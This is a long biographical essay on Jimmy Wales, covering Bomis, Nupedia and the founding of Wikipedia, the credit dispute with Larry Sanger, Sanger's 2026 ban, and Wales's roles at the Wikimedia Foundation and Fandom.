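# Jimmy Wales: from Bomis to Wikipedia and the defence of open knowledge

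## What did Jimmy Wales do before Wikipedia?

Jimmy Wales is an American-born internet entrepreneur who launched Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia, with the philosopher Larry Sanger in January 2001, using money from his web company. Since 2003 he has sat on the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the US non-profit that hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects.

Wikipedia combines wiki software with a kind of copyright licence. A wiki is a website that any visitor can edit and that keeps every past version of its pages. A visitor presses an edit button, changes the text in the browser and saves it, and the new version goes up at once without anyone's approval. Other users can follow the edits on a list of recent changes, compare any two versions of a page and restore the better one. According to Isaacson's *You Can Look It Up* (2014), the programmer Ward Cunningham built the first wiki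 in 1995 so that software developers could trade ideas. He took the name from the Hawaiian word for "quick".

Copyright normally requires people to ask permission before they reuse a text. A free licence gives that permission in advance, letting anyone copy, change and redistribute a work, even commercially, on stated conditions such as giving credit. In *Jimmy Wales at SIMS*, a 2005 talk at Berkeley, Wales credited the list of freedoms behind such licences to Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and stressed that "free" means liberty and not price. By then more than 200 websites were republishing Wikipedia's articles, many of them beside advertisements. Wales also argued that a free licence makes it easier to write in a group, because contributors who know anyone may change their text are less inclined to guard it as their own.

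### School and university

Wales grew up in Huntsville, Alabama, a centre of the US space programme, where his father managed a grocery store. His mother, Doris, and grandmother, Erma, ran a small private school, which he attended through the eighth grade, mostly in a year group of four. The school taught grades one to four together and grades five to eight together. Time magazine described this as home schooling, but Wales corrected the description in a 2005 interview on the US television network C-SPAN. He called the school's philosophy "Montessori influenced", after the method that lets children choose much of their own work. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Jimmy Wales on Systems and Incentives (Ep. 109)* (2020) that the school "wasn't technically Montessori" but gave pupils a lot of free time.

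He spent much of that time reading encyclopedias. His parents had bought a World Book from a door-to-door salesman in 1969, according to *Know It All* (Schiff, 2006). Wales enjoyed pasting in the stickers that pointed readers from old entries to the annual supplements. He also traces his wariness of government to the school. He told C-SPAN that state inspectors complained its books were too old, even though, by his account, its pupils were often two grades ahead of the public schools. He gave no figures for that comparison.

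After attending a college-preparatory high school, Wales earned a bachelor's degree in finance from Auburn University in 1986. He entered the doctoral programme in finance at the University of Alabama, left with a master's degree, and enrolled in a second doctoral programme at Indiana University, where he also taught. By his account, he finished the course work in both programmes. In Reason's *Wikipedia and Beyond*, he said he never completed a dissertation largely because he "got bored".

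He did publish one piece of research. *The pricing of index options when the underlying assets all follow a lognormal diffusion* (Brooks, Corson and Wales, 1994) deals with options on a stock index, whose payoff depends on a weighted sum of many share prices. The standard Black–Scholes formula assumes a single asset whose price follows a lognormal diffusion, a continuous random path on which the logarithm of the future price is normally distributed. A sum of lognormal variables is not lognormal, so the formula does not strictly apply to an index whose shares each follow such a diffusion. When Cowen described the paper as a criticism of Black–Scholes, Wales replied that it only extended the model to another case, and called the result "a huge, complicated mathematical mess".

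### Chicago Options Associates

In 1994 Wales left Indiana to join Chicago Options Associates, a firm that traded futures and options. Both are contracts to buy or sell something later at a set price, but the holder of an option can choose not to go through with it. Wales bet on movements in interest rates and currencies. The Internet Hall of Fame lists him as the firm's research director from 1994 to 2000, and Wales told C-SPAN that he worked in trading during the same years.

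According to other accounts, Wales gave up finance in 1996 to found Bomis, a web company. Chozick (2013) writes in *Jimmy Wales Is Not an Internet Billionaire* that he worked "briefly" as a trader, and dates Bomis to 1996. Schiff writes that he traded from 1994 and founded the portal only after moving to San Diego four years later.

Most of this is consistent if the two jobs overlapped. Michael Davis, who ran Chicago Options Associates and managed Wales there, also co-founded Bomis, so Wales did not have to leave the firm to start the company. Reason says Wales traded for six years. Counting from 1994, that would run to 2000, well after the move to California. The founding date has a similar explanation. In Isaacson's account, the partners started Bomis in 1996 and tried several ideas, including a Chicago business directory, which suggests that they still lived there. The site Bomis became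 known for came after the move.

Wales may not have stopped trading in 2000. He told C-SPAN that he stopped in "2000-ish", while living in St. Petersburg, Florida, but earlier in the same interview he said that he was living in California when Wikipedia began in January 2001. Either he kept trading a little after 2000 or he misremembered the place. It is also unclear how he divided his time between the firm and Bomis after 1996.

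The money Wales made as a trader later allowed him to work without a salary. According to an Atlantic Monthly article excerpted by the History News Network, he has repeatedly said he made "enough". Reason magazine described it as enough to cover his mortgage for life. In 2007, the only estimate of his fortune that Reason could find was below $1 million, from a deleted passage of his own Wikipedia entry.

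### Bomis

Wales founded Bomis with Davis and Tim Shell, whom he knew from philosophy mailing lists. The name stood, half in jest, for "Bitter Old Men in Suits". Search engines were still poor in 1996, and people often found websites through hand-sorted directories or web rings. A web ring linked sites on one subject with a shared navigation bar, so readers could click from one site to the next. Bomis let users build these rings, which gave it many pages at little cost, and it sold advertising. Isaacson lists a used-car ring with pictures, a food-ordering service and a sports ring among the early ventures.

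After moving to San Diego, the company settled on a male audience. Its rings covered films, sport and female celebrities, and its blog, the Bomis Babe Report, published photographs of scantily clad celebrities and pornographic actresses. A subscription section sold more explicit material.

Wales has been touchy about how far this made Bomis a pornography business. On C-SPAN he called it a "guy-oriented search engine" with a market like that of the men's magazine Maxim, and said the story of the dirty pictures was much exaggerated. According to Reason, he would send reporters who brought up his past as a "porn king" a link to a pornography category in Yahoo's directory, implying that the head of Yahoo must be one too. Chozick quotes him as writing in 2005, the year he also edited Wikipedia's account of Bomis, that the "mature audience" part of the business brought in "significantly less than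 10 percent of total revenues". Schiff put pornographic videos and blogs at about a tenth of revenue, without giving a source.

Those figures are roughly right, but they probably understate how much the company depended on sexual content. Terry Foote, Bomis's advertising director, said that 99 percent of searches on the site were for nude women. Both claims can be true, since a tenth of revenue may have come from adult products while much of the advertising money came from visitors looking for nude pictures. Wales's comparison with Maxim fits such a business fairly well. His comparison with Yahoo is weaker, because pornography was a small part of what Yahoo offered.

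Bomis never grew large, but its profits paid for Nupedia, the expert-reviewed encyclopedia from which Wikipedia developed. Running Bomis may also have taught Wales the value of letting users supply the content. Isaacson writes that the rings showed him this, and that the crowd of sports bettors on the site set more accurate opening odds than any single expert could. Isaacson gives no figures for the bettors' record, and the story presumably comes from Wales.

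### The ideas Wales credits

Wales has named several intellectual influences, nearly always in interviews after Wikipedia became famous, but there is evidence of his interest in Ayn Rand from before then. Rand was a Russian-born American novelist whose philosophy, Objectivism, treats reason as the only means of knowledge and defends individual rights against the use of force. Wales read *The Fountainhead* at about 20, while he was at Auburn. Its hero, the architect Howard Roark, works in a quarry rather than put up buildings he does not believe in. Wales told C-SPAN that he took "the virtue of independence" from the book. He applied it to his own work, caring more about how he did it than what it paid.

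By his Indiana years he was running a mailing list on Rand. On 23 September 1992, Wales (1992) wrote from a university address to an internet discussion group, inviting readers to join the "Moderated Discussion of Objectivist Philosophy", which was about to work through a new book on Rand's thought chapter by chapter. *Objectivist Origins of Wikipedia* (skirchner, 2006) quotes an Atlantic Monthly account in which he started an "Ayn Rand Philosophy Discussion List" in 1989. The dates need not conflict, since the 1992 message advertised a list that already existed. The two names may refer to the same list or to different ones.

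Running the list gave Wales practice at keeping strangers civil while they argued in writing, a skill he would need later. He let almost anyone join, discouraged personal attacks, and, in a posting quoted by Isaacson, described his method as "a sort of behind-the-scenes prodding". In Econlib's *Jimbo and Me* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan remembers that he and Wales also had a long debate in the mid-1990s about the foundations of Rand's ethics, on a list that Larry Sanger had set up. Caplan's account is independent evidence of Wales's interest in Rand and of how early Wales and Sanger moved in the same circle.

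Rand is an odd influence on Wikipedia, which volunteers write and a charity runs on donations. *Wales and Objectivism*, a blog post, quotes a biographer of Rand as saying that the sensibilities at the root of Wikipedia "seemed to both embody and defy Rand's beliefs". Wales has become more selective about her ideas. In 2020 he told Cowen that he still thought her theory of how people form concepts was underrated, but that her writing lacked kindness. He also said that he had moved from something like "crush the state" at 21 to preferring gradual change.

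The evidence that multiplayer text games influenced Wales is weaker. While at Alabama in the late 1980s, he played multi-user dungeons, or MUDs, in which people at different computers explore an imaginary world together by typing commands. According to the Atlantic article excerpted by the History News Network, these games first showed him how networked computers could help people cooperate voluntarily on a large scale. That may well be right, but it is the magazine's interpretation, and Wales did not mention the games to either C-SPAN or Cowen. The same article also reports that he showed no sign at the time of wanting a career in technology.

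"One can't understand my ideas about Wikipedia without understanding Hayek," Wales wrote in a blog post quoted by Reason. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, published "The Use of Knowledge in Society" in 1945, during a long dispute over whether a central authority could plan an economy. When the hosts of Chicago Booth's *You Can't Buy Trust* asked Wales why the essay was central to his thinking, he began with that dispute.

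Hayek argued that the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among people who each know something about their own trade, machines or customers, and that much of it goes out of date before anyone could report it upwards. He concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions. They still need to know how their plans fit in with everyone else's, and they can learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise on it without having to know why.

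The first half of this argument applies to an encyclopedia more easily than the second. Facts about birds or railway stations are also scattered among people, and a wiki lets each of them add a fragment without going through a central office. But Wikipedia has no prices, so its contributors have to settle their differences by talking. Wales seems to have recognised this. In his Berkeley talk, he rejected the idea that thousands of strangers each add a little, like ants, until a coherent work emerges. He had counted the edits to the English edition and found that 615 people, 0.7 percent of its users, had made about half of them. He attributed the quality of the articles to a community whose members knew one another.

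Wales told Schiff that he had read the essay as an undergraduate and thought of it again in the 1990s, when he began to read about open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", by the programmer Eric Raymond, impressed him most. Raymond contrasted programs that a small group builds in private and releases when finished, like a cathedral, with programs such as the Linux operating system, whose developers publish early versions and let many users find and fix the faults. Raymond argued that if enough people look, almost any bug will be easy for someone to fix. "It opened my eyes to the possibility of mass collaboration," Wales said.

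Only Wales can say how the two essays influenced him, though his account has stayed much the same. On C-SPAN in 2005 he again gave free software as the source of the idea, and said he had realised that the same kind of collaboration could work in other fields. This was a bigger step than he made it sound, because a faulty program tends to crash or give a wrong result that somebody sees, whereas a false sentence in an encyclopedia can go unnoticed until someone who knows better reads it.

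## Who founded Wikipedia, and what was Wales's part?

Nupedia, the first encyclopedia that Wales paid for, had experts check each article for errors before publication. Larry Sanger, who ran both Nupedia and Wikipedia at the start, gives the fullest account of how Nupedia began and how Wikipedia grew out of it in his memoir, *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*. When he published it in April 2005, he and Wales already disagreed about who deserved the credit, but he conceded a good deal to Wales.

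### Nupedia

By 1999 Wales wanted to start a free encyclopedia that volunteers would write together. In January 2000 Sanger, then finishing a doctorate in philosophy at Ohio State University, emailed Wales and several other acquaintances for comments on a planned blog. Wales replied with the encyclopedia idea and asked whether Sanger would lead it. He wanted a philosopher for the job, on the condition that Sanger finish the doctorate quickly. Sanger moved to San Diego in early February as an employee of Bomis. When he asked how much freedom he had, Wales said that Sanger would make most of the decisions.

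Nupedia opened on 9 March 2000. Anyone could propose and write an article, but the editors and reviewers were experts, mostly with doctorates. They settled on a seven-step process. An editor assigned the topic to a writer and found a lead reviewer, who assessed the draft. An open review came next, followed by two rounds of copy-editing, one led and one open. The article went online only after final approval. Sanger had argued that an encyclopedia open to everyone needed both expert managers and an unusually strict procedure. In the memoir he still defended the experts but admitted that he had been wrong about the procedure.

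Few volunteers had the patience for Nupedia, which had published two full-length articles by November 2000. Sanger recruited hard all year, offering T-shirts, coffee cups and eventually cash prizes, according to Reagle (2010) in *The Pursuit of the Universal Encyclopedia*. About 2,000 people had joined the mailing list by January 2001.

In a 2009 speech, Wales recalled drafting a Nupedia article on Robert Merton, an economist who shared a Nobel prize for work on the pricing of options. Wales knew the subject from his own trading and research, but the draft would have gone to eminent finance professors for review, and he was too intimidated to submit it. He said this was when he realised that Nupedia was not going to work. Unpaid contributors had even less reason to persevere than Wales, who was paying for the project.

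### From Nupedia to Wikipedia

In the autumn of 2000 Wales and Sanger agreed that Nupedia was too slow. Sanger proposed two or three simpler systems, but he recalls that Wales rejected them all because Bomis could not afford more programmers.

On 2 January 2001 Sanger had dinner at a Mexican restaurant in San Diego with Ben Kovitz, a programmer he and Wales knew from the philosophy mailing lists. Kovitz explained how Ward Cunningham's wiki worked. Sanger had never seen a wiki, but he thought at once that it would suit an encyclopedia, and Bomis could set one up without hiring anyone. He wrote a proposal to Wales that night or the next morning. The text is lost, but Sanger vaguely recalls that Wales liked the idea and also had doubts.

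On 10 January Sanger proposed the plan to Nupedia's mailing list in a message titled "Let's make a wiki", and the Nupedia wiki went live the same day. The public would draft articles there, and Nupedia's reviewers would put them through the usual process. Most of Nupedia's advisory board did not want to be involved, because they thought a wiki too informal for a serious reference work. Wales and Sanger therefore relaunched it at a separate address, Wikipedia.com, on 15 January. Sanger came up with the name.

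Wales was nervous about letting anyone edit. He has said that he used to wake at night to check what people had added.

### Why Nupedia stalled and the wiki grew

Wales told Wired for a March 2005 article that Nupedia had produced 12 articles after 18 months and more than $250,000. Sanger objected that the number after 18 months was "just over 20", a figure he had already published in July 2001. The two may have been thinking of different dates. Wikipedia launched only 11 months after Sanger arrived, and 12 is a plausible count for that point, while Sanger's figure fits the following summer. If Wales's cost figure is right, each article had cost about $21,000 on his count or $12,000 on Sanger's.

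Wikipedia had about 600 articles by the end of January 2001 and 3,900 in May, according to Sanger's memoir. Wired put the total at 200 after the first month and 18,000 after a year. In *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II*, Sanger recorded 6,000 articles on 8 July and 13,000 on 4 October. Article counts somewhat overstate Wikipedia's lead over Nupedia, since a Nupedia article had passed expert review and a new Wikipedia article might be a rough start, but the difference is still enormous.

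Wikipedia grew mainly because people could add a single fact without finishing an article or having a professor review it. Nupedia also gave it a head start, since many early contributors came from Nupedia's mailing list and already knew what an encyclopedia article should look like. As Google indexed more pages, more visitors arrived, and some of them wrote more pages. Links from Slashdot, a popular technology news site, brought further waves of newcomers.

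Sanger has never accepted that Nupedia had to fail. As Wikipedia grew, Wales asked him to spend more time on it, and Nupedia suffered. By the winter of 2001 Sanger had persuaded the advisory board to accept a two-step review like that of an academic journal, but he never had time to introduce it. He believes the new process would soon have produced thousands of articles. Nupedia had published articles on 24 topics when its server crashed in September 2003, and nobody restored it.

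Sanger tried a similar idea in 2006, when he founded Citizendium, a wiki whose contributors used their real names and worked under the guidance of experts. By April 2026 it had about 16,400 articles, of which 145 had passed expert review. This makes Sanger's forecast of thousands of reviewed articles look optimistic, but it is not a fair test of the two-step plan, because Citizendium, unlike Nupedia in 2001, had to compete with an established Wikipedia.

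### The evidence for two founders

*My role in Wikipedia (links)*, a page on Sanger's website, collects early documents that describe him as a founder. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that Sanger "founded Wikipedia with Mr. Wales", and Technology Review called the site the brainchild of both men. Wikipedia's first press release, in January 2002, named both as founders and credited Wales with the financial backing and Sanger with leading the project. In August 2002, months after Sanger had left, Wales introduced himself to a mailing list as "co-founder of Nupedia and Wikipedia".

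Sanger also did much of the work of turning an empty website into an encyclopedia, recruiting contributors and writing many of the first rules. In one of these, "Ignore All Rules", he told people who found rules discouraging to disregard them and get on with writing. He meant it as a temporary joke and was dismayed when later editors took it as the essence of the project. He also started the page "What Wikipedia is not", which excluded dictionary entries and other unsuitable material, and he carried over Nupedia's ban on original research.

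Wales and Sanger share the credit for the neutrality rule, which they agreed on for Nupedia in 2000. Under an early version on Wikipedia, writers were supposed to attribute a controversial opinion to the people who held it instead of stating it as fact. Wales then started the "Neutral Point of View" policy page.

One of the first contributors recalled in 2005 that Sanger "seemed to run the show" on the wiki, and that Wales did much less there directly. The contributor added that this made sense, because Wales had hired somebody to do the job. Sanger chose the testimony that appears on his website, so we can't infer much from it about what early contributors thought in general. The press reports and Wales's own message are stronger evidence, because they date from before the quarrel.

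### The evidence for Wales alone

Wales's claim to be the sole founder rests on the idea, the money and his authority over Sanger. Sanger's memoir supports the first two. He wrote that the idea of an open, collaborative encyclopedia was "entirely Jimmy's, not mine", that Bomis provided all the funding, and that he was "merely a grateful employee". But he also claimed a separate idea, writing that "adapting wiki technology to the task of building an encyclopedia was mine".

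Wales has sometimes disputed this second idea too. In April 2005 he said that Jeremy Rosenfeld, another Bomis employee, had first suggested a wiki encyclopedia. The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, covered the argument in *Historical retrospective triggers lively debate*. Sanger rejoined Wikipedia's mailing list after three years away to object. Wales replied that he was only pointing out interesting trivia, and endorsed a message that called Sanger the main person who held the early project together.

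Rosenfeld may well have told Wales about wikis before Sanger did, but that would not mean his suggestion led to Wikipedia, and Wales's earlier statements support Sanger's claim. In October 2001 Wales wrote that "Larry had the idea to use Wiki software" for a separate project. At the end of the 2005 exchange, Sanger argued that although hundreds of people had probably thought of a wiki encyclopedia, his own proposal had led directly to Wikipedia. Wales answered, "Of course I 'admit' it," with a smiley.

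Wales wrote later in 2005 that Sanger had worked "under my direct supervision at every stage of the process". Sanger remembers a hands-off manager who set the broad direction and left him to work out the details. The two descriptions differ mainly in emphasis, since an employer can leave somebody alone and still make the final decisions. Wales did have the final say over the budget. He turned down Sanger's earlier proposals because of their cost, and in February 2002 Bomis, which was losing money after the collapse of the internet boom, stopped paying Sanger's salary.

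Sanger resigned from both projects on 1 March. The 2005 Wired article quoted Wales as saying that the wiki model was "too distributed" for an editor in chief, which suggested that the job had become pointless. Sanger replied that he was the last of several recent employees Bomis had laid off to save money, though he agreed Wikipedia could survive without him. The layoff confirms that he was an employee, but offers little evidence of who had started the site a year earlier.

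### Two senses of "founder"

Sanger's distinction between businesses and communities helps to sort this evidence. He argues that the founders of a business are often the people who first fund it, while the founders of a community are the people with the most personal influence in getting it started.

If paying for the project makes someone a founder, Sanger has no claim, but Wales's claim to be the only founder is also weak. The money came from Bomis, so his partners Tim Shell and Michael Davis would qualify too. Wales can reply that he was the one who persuaded Bomis to invest, and Sanger agrees.

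If founding Wikipedia means building its community, Sanger has the better claim for the first 14 months, when organising that community was his full-time job. But Wales took part from the beginning, and after Sanger left, Wales oversaw the project while leaving the volunteers largely to govern themselves. "Co-founder" seems the right word for both men, because Sanger's proposal rescued an encyclopedia project that would not have existed without Wales, who might otherwise have gone on paying for Nupedia.

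Smallbones (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that Sanger is not a co-founder, in *Is Larry Sanger the co-founder of Wikipedia?*, published in The Signpost that August. The article uses three tests drawn from business usage: a founder puts in money and time before the legal entity exists, keeps control through shares or a formal office, and makes the final decisions or delegates them to employees. Smallbones argues that Sanger fails all three because he did not help found Bomis or the Wikimedia Foundation, owned no part of either and worked under Wales.

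The point about control is sound, but the first two tests are about founding an organisation, and in January 2001 Wikipedia was a website owned by an existing company. Nobody claims that Sanger founded Bomis or the foundation. Smallbones also relies heavily on the phrase "merely a grateful employee", which in the memoir describes how Sanger felt about being hired for Nupedia, a year before Wikipedia existed.

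Smallbones has a stronger case about the first press release, which Sanger appears to have written alone, though Sanger recalls that Wales approved and posted it. Either way, press releases in January 2003 and February 2004, after Sanger had left, again named both men as founders. Smallbones mentions both releases and notes that Wales posted the 2003 one.

Smallbones's article appeared in the Wikipedia editors' own newspaper two months after they had banned Sanger, who had been attacking them for years. Readers therefore have reason to check its argument closely, and Smallbones quotes enough of the contrary evidence for them to do so.

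### The 2005 edits and the walkout

In December 2005 the technology writer Rogers Cadenhead went through the public edit history of Wales's Wikipedia biography and counted 18 changes from Wales's own account, seven of them to sentences that credited Sanger as a co-founder (*Wikipedia Founder Looks Out for Number 1*, Cadenhead, 2005). On 28 October Wales had changed "Wales and Sanger set up Wikipedia" to "Wales set up Wikipedia". Other editors put Sanger back, and Wales removed him again later that day, then again on 9 November and 1 December.

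The next day, less than eight months after he had "admitted" Sanger's part, Wales edited the text to credit Rosenfeld instead of Sanger with first thinking of using a wiki. But he also corrected a line that credited Rosenfeld, rather than his former employee Sanger, with the name Wikipedia. Other changes softened descriptions of Bomis's sexual content, for instance from "softcore pornography" to "adult content".

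Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves because they are poor judges of what is fair. Wales told Wired News that he had wanted to correct factual errors and give a more rounded account, according to an extract in TeachPrivacy's *Wikipedia and Anonymity*. He also apologised for the edits, and BetaNews' *Wikipedia Credibility Under Fire Again* (2005) reported that he regretted them. Sanger accused him of trying to rewrite history. In 2009 Sanger suggested a financial motive, saying that Wales had begun to leave him out of the story in 2004, the year Wales co-founded the for-profit wiki host now called Fandom. The timing is consistent with that motive but does not establish it.

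Since then Wales has mostly dismissed the question. In 2009 he called the controversy "silly" and said that the community, rather than he or Sanger, had made Wikipedia. In 2013 he told The New York Times that it was "the dumbest controversy in the history of the world". In November 2025 the German journalist Tilo Jung asked about it at the start of an interview for the podcast Jung & Naiv. Wales called the questions stupid and walked out after less than a minute.

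### Sanger's ban

Sanger has criticised Wikipedia for most of the time since he left, at first for its lack of respect for experts and more recently for what he sees as a left-wing bias. In 2026 he returned to propose "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a group of editors who would bring a wider range of views to the site. While other editors were debating whether to allow it, he posted about the debate to his roughly 90,000 followers on X, with a link.

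Wikipedia calls this canvassing, and forbids it because editors settle disputes by discussion, which an outside crowd can easily overwhelm. On 22 June 2026 the editors of the English edition banned Sanger. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administrator who closed the discussion found general agreement that he had canvassed and was "not here to constructively build the encyclopedia". Many editors also feared that he was calling for "outing", the exposure of pseudonymous editors' real names. Sanger has long argued that administrators should be publicly identifiable. His opponents answer that repressive governments have jailed editors whose names became known.

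Sanger says an ideological clique punished him for trying to bring in other views. He told 404 Media that he had faced a "kangaroo court" without formal charges or a separate judge (*Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*). He has a point about the procedure, because an administrator banned him before the discussion had been open for the required minimum of 72 hours. Another administrator lifted the ban and reimposed it once that time had passed.

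The charge of canvassing is harder to dismiss. Sanger worded his post fairly neutrally, noting that many editors opposed the project and many supported it, but he sent it to an audience likely to take his side. When a follower asked about joining, he replied that a straight answer might get him blocked, so he evidently knew there was a rule. An administrator told 404 Media that they had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier.

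Whether Sanger deserved an indefinite ban is more debatable. Some editors wanted to keep him out of policy discussions but let him work on articles. The proposal drew significant support but no consensus. In the comments under the Signpost report, one editor argued that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough. Another had voted for the ban because he believed Sanger was making credible threats to individual editors.

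## What has Wales run since, and how did each project fare?

Until Larry Sanger left in 2002, Bomis considered funding Wikipedia with advertisements. Many volunteers hated the idea. In February 2002, a large group of contributors to the Spanish edition left to start their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared advertising. Wales had thought at first that Wikipedia could be a business. He told C-SPAN in 2005 that he changed his mind as the community grew, because the volunteers wanted a non-profit and giving everyone a free encyclopedia was a charitable aim.

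### The Wikimedia Foundation

Wales announced the Wikimedia Foundation on 20 June 2003, and Wikipedia's domain names and intellectual property passed to it from Bomis.

He also had a practical reason for running Wikipedia as a charity. In 2005 it ran on about 90 servers and had one employee, its lead software developer. A couple of dozen volunteers had full access to the machines and restarted any that failed. Wales told C-SPAN that Wikipedia could not have paid staff to do this without advertising, and that people would not give their time to the "Make Jimbo Rich Fund".

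Donors also gave about $240,000 to a fundraiser that year, exceeding its goal of $200,000. The foundation has since grown to about 650 staff, with revenue of $207.5 million in 2026. Most of its money still comes from small donations, though some large companies, including AI developers, now pay for faster access to its content.

Wales once estimated that Wikipedia was worth $3 billion, and has often joked that giving it away was both the dumbest and the smartest thing he ever did. It would have been hard to make that much money from it, because advertisements might have driven away many of the people who wrote it.

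Wales chaired the foundation's board until 2006 and has since been chairman emeritus, an honorary title. He has never taken pay for his work there. In March 2008 Danny Wool, a former employee, accused Wales of spending the foundation's money on recreation and said Wales had lost the use of his foundation credit card partly for that reason. Wales denied the claim about the card. Florence Devouard, who then chaired the board, and a former interim director said he had done nothing wrong and had used his own money when he lacked a receipt. In private, though, Devouard reproached him for "constantly trying to rewrite the past".

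Later that year the board reorganised itself and reserved a "community founder" seat for Wales. The board fills this seat without a vote by editors. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Amended Bylaws Articles IV & V* (2020) allows the board to appoint him to any number of three-year terms but does not require it to renew them. Other trustees must leave after three terms. Notes of a public call published by the Wikimedia Foundation (2024) record that the board voted that June to give him another three years, which takes his current term into 2027.

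Wales's founder's seat gives him one vote on the Wikimedia Foundation's board of up to 16. He is neither the foundation's chair nor its head, though some profiles still describe him that way. Lorenzo Losa's term as chair began on 10 December 2025, according to the foundation, and Bernadette Meehan became chief executive in January 2026. Wales has a similar seat on the board of the Wikimedia Endowment, an investment fund that held $169 million in June 2025 and is meant to support the projects in the long run.

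Wales also founded a British charity, the Jimmy Wales Foundation for Freedom of Expression, after the ruler of Dubai gave him a prize. Wales felt unable to accept it because of Dubai's censorship laws, but says he could not give it back.

### Wales's authority among editors

As a board member, Wales has a say in the foundation's budget and in who runs it. The foundation leaves the content of Wikipedia's articles to the volunteers, and his standing among them is separate from his board seat.

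Wales has always rejected the label "benevolent dictator", which programmers use for a founder who keeps the last word on a project. When C-SPAN asked him about the term "god king", he said that it was wiki slang for a server's owner who bans people arbitrarily and imposes his own views, and that Wikipedia's editors did not really call him that. He compares himself to a constitutional monarch. In 2020 he said that he had "no real power", only the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. These are the three rights that the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot ascribed to the British Crown.

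Wales had much more power in May 2010, when he deleted sexually explicit images from Wikimedia Commons, which stores the images and other media that Wikipedia and its sister projects share. He believed the images he deleted appealed only to "prurient interests", and he encouraged others to delete such images too. Volunteers on Commons protested that he had acted hastily and without consulting them.

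The Signpost's *Commons deletions* (2010) put the number of deleted images closer to 400 than to the thousands Fox News had reported, and noted that volunteers had already restored many of them. Wales suggested several times that he had averted a crisis. The deletions did little to prevent bad publicity, if that was his aim, because Fox News used them as evidence that the problem had been even worse before.

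Wales then gave up many of his technical privileges. eWEEK's *Wikipedia's Wales Scales Back Founder Flag After Angering Editors* quotes a foundation spokesman who stressed that Wales had done so "voluntarily". Nobody took the privileges from him, but he acted in the middle of a revolt. The Signpost (2023) found that the argument died down once he gave them up, and that most of the images had returned to Commons. However, deleting an image also removes it from every article that uses it, and it is unclear whether volunteers ever repaired all of those articles.

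Wales kept considerable powers on the English Wikipedia for another 13 years. He was an administrator, so he could delete pages and block accounts. He also had "checkuser" rights, which reveal the internet addresses behind accounts, and "oversight" rights, which hide material even from administrators. He lost all three after a blunder in April 2023.

Someone had told Wales that Bradv, a respected administrator, was recommending a firm called WikiExperts, which had charged a customer $15,000 for a Wikipedia article. Wales asked Bradv on a public page whether this was true and said that, if so, Bradv should not be an administrator. Kolbe, Aymatth2 and colleagues (2023), in *Staff departures at Wikimedia Foundation, Jimbo hands in the bits*, describe how other experienced editors rushed to Bradv's defence. Members of the arbitration committee, the elected panel that rules on editors' conduct,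 thought a swindler had obviously been posing as Bradv. The firm had also claimed half a dozen other administrators as its own. One arbitrator said anyone who dealt with paid editing could have told Wales at once that it was a scam.

When a former arbitrator asked the committee to take up the case, Wales requested the removal of his own rights. He kept the "founder flag", a special status for his account, as a courtesy. Kolbe and colleagues report that the flag no longer let him give advanced rights to himself or others, a power he could have used to undo his resignation. According to The Wikipedian's *The Top 10 Wikipedia Stories of 2023 (Part 2)*, editors also deleted an old rule that let Wales hear appeals against the committee's decisions, a power he had never used. The blog concluded that he was now "just another Wikipedia editor", apart from having started Wikipedia.

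Wales's next big dispute with the editors fits his comparison much better. In November 2025 he wrote on the discussion page of the English article "Gaza genocide" that it broke the neutrality policy by asserting that Israel was committing genocide. He called the article "a particularly egregious example" of the problem. Other editors replied that he was dismissing the assessments of organisations they regarded as impartial.

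Both sides could appeal to that policy, which requires attribution for contested claims but not for established facts. Wales thought the genocide claim was contested, and his opponents thought the evidence had established it. He had no special power to settle the matter. But the press reported his comment, which it was very unlikely to do for an ordinary editor, so he still had a good deal of influence over what people argued about.

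### Fandom and Wikia Search

Wales started his most successful company in 2004 with Angela Beesley, whom Wikipedia's editors had elected to the foundation's board. The company, now called Fandom, was first named Wikicities and then Wikia. It hosts wikis on subjects too specialised or too frivolous for an educational charity. Wales told C-SPAN that an early success was a Star Wars site, where fans documented the whole history of the series and discussed their theories about it. Fandom's largest wikis include Wookieepedia, on Star Wars, and Memory Alpha, on Star Trek.

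Fans write the articles for nothing, and the company earns money from the advertisements beside them. In 2005 it was very small and was raising money from investors to buy servers. Gil Penchina, a former vice president of eBay, replaced Wales as chief executive on 5 June 2006 and announced in September 2009 that the company had become profitable. A group backed by the private equity firm TPG bought it in 2018. *Jimmy Wales*, a short profile from the World Economic Forum, describes Fandom as privately owned. Wales still has the title of president.

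Fandom's success complicates what Wales said about the "Make Jimbo Rich Fund". People evidently will write for a profit-making site if they love the subject, but they seem less willing to maintain its servers. In the same interview, Wales contrasted Wikipedia, whose servers volunteers kept running, with Wikicities, which needed investors' money.

Wikia's attempt to compete with Google went badly. Wikia Search opened to the public in January 2008. It was open source, so anyone could inspect how it ranked websites, whereas Google keeps the details of its ranking secret, partly to make it harder for website owners to cheat. Wales also wanted users to improve the results by rating and editing them, much as they improved articles on Wikipedia. Wikia abandoned the project in March 2009.

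The obvious difficulty with the idea was that a search engine has to answer millions of different queries, and a volunteer who fixes the results for one does nothing for most of the others. Few people had a reason to use the site until the results were good, and the results were unlikely to improve without many users.

### The Knowledge Engine

Search caused trouble for Wales again in 2016, this time at the Wikimedia Foundation. In 2015, the foundation had begun work on the Knowledge Engine, a system for finding trustworthy information online, to reduce its dependence on commercial search engines. The Knight Foundation, a US charity, contributed $250,000.

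The plan surprised even some of the foundation's staff, and editors learned about parts of it from leaked documents. Many editors were furious, because they were used to discussing far smaller matters in public. In 2015 the board had removed James Heilman, a trustee the editors had elected. Heilman later said his efforts to make the grant public had been a factor. The foundation's executive director, Lila Tretikov, resigned in March 2016, and editors elected Heilman to the board again in 2017.

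The complaint was that Wales had a conflict of interest. He sat on the board of a charity that might spend a lot of money on search research, and his company Wikia could benefit from the results.

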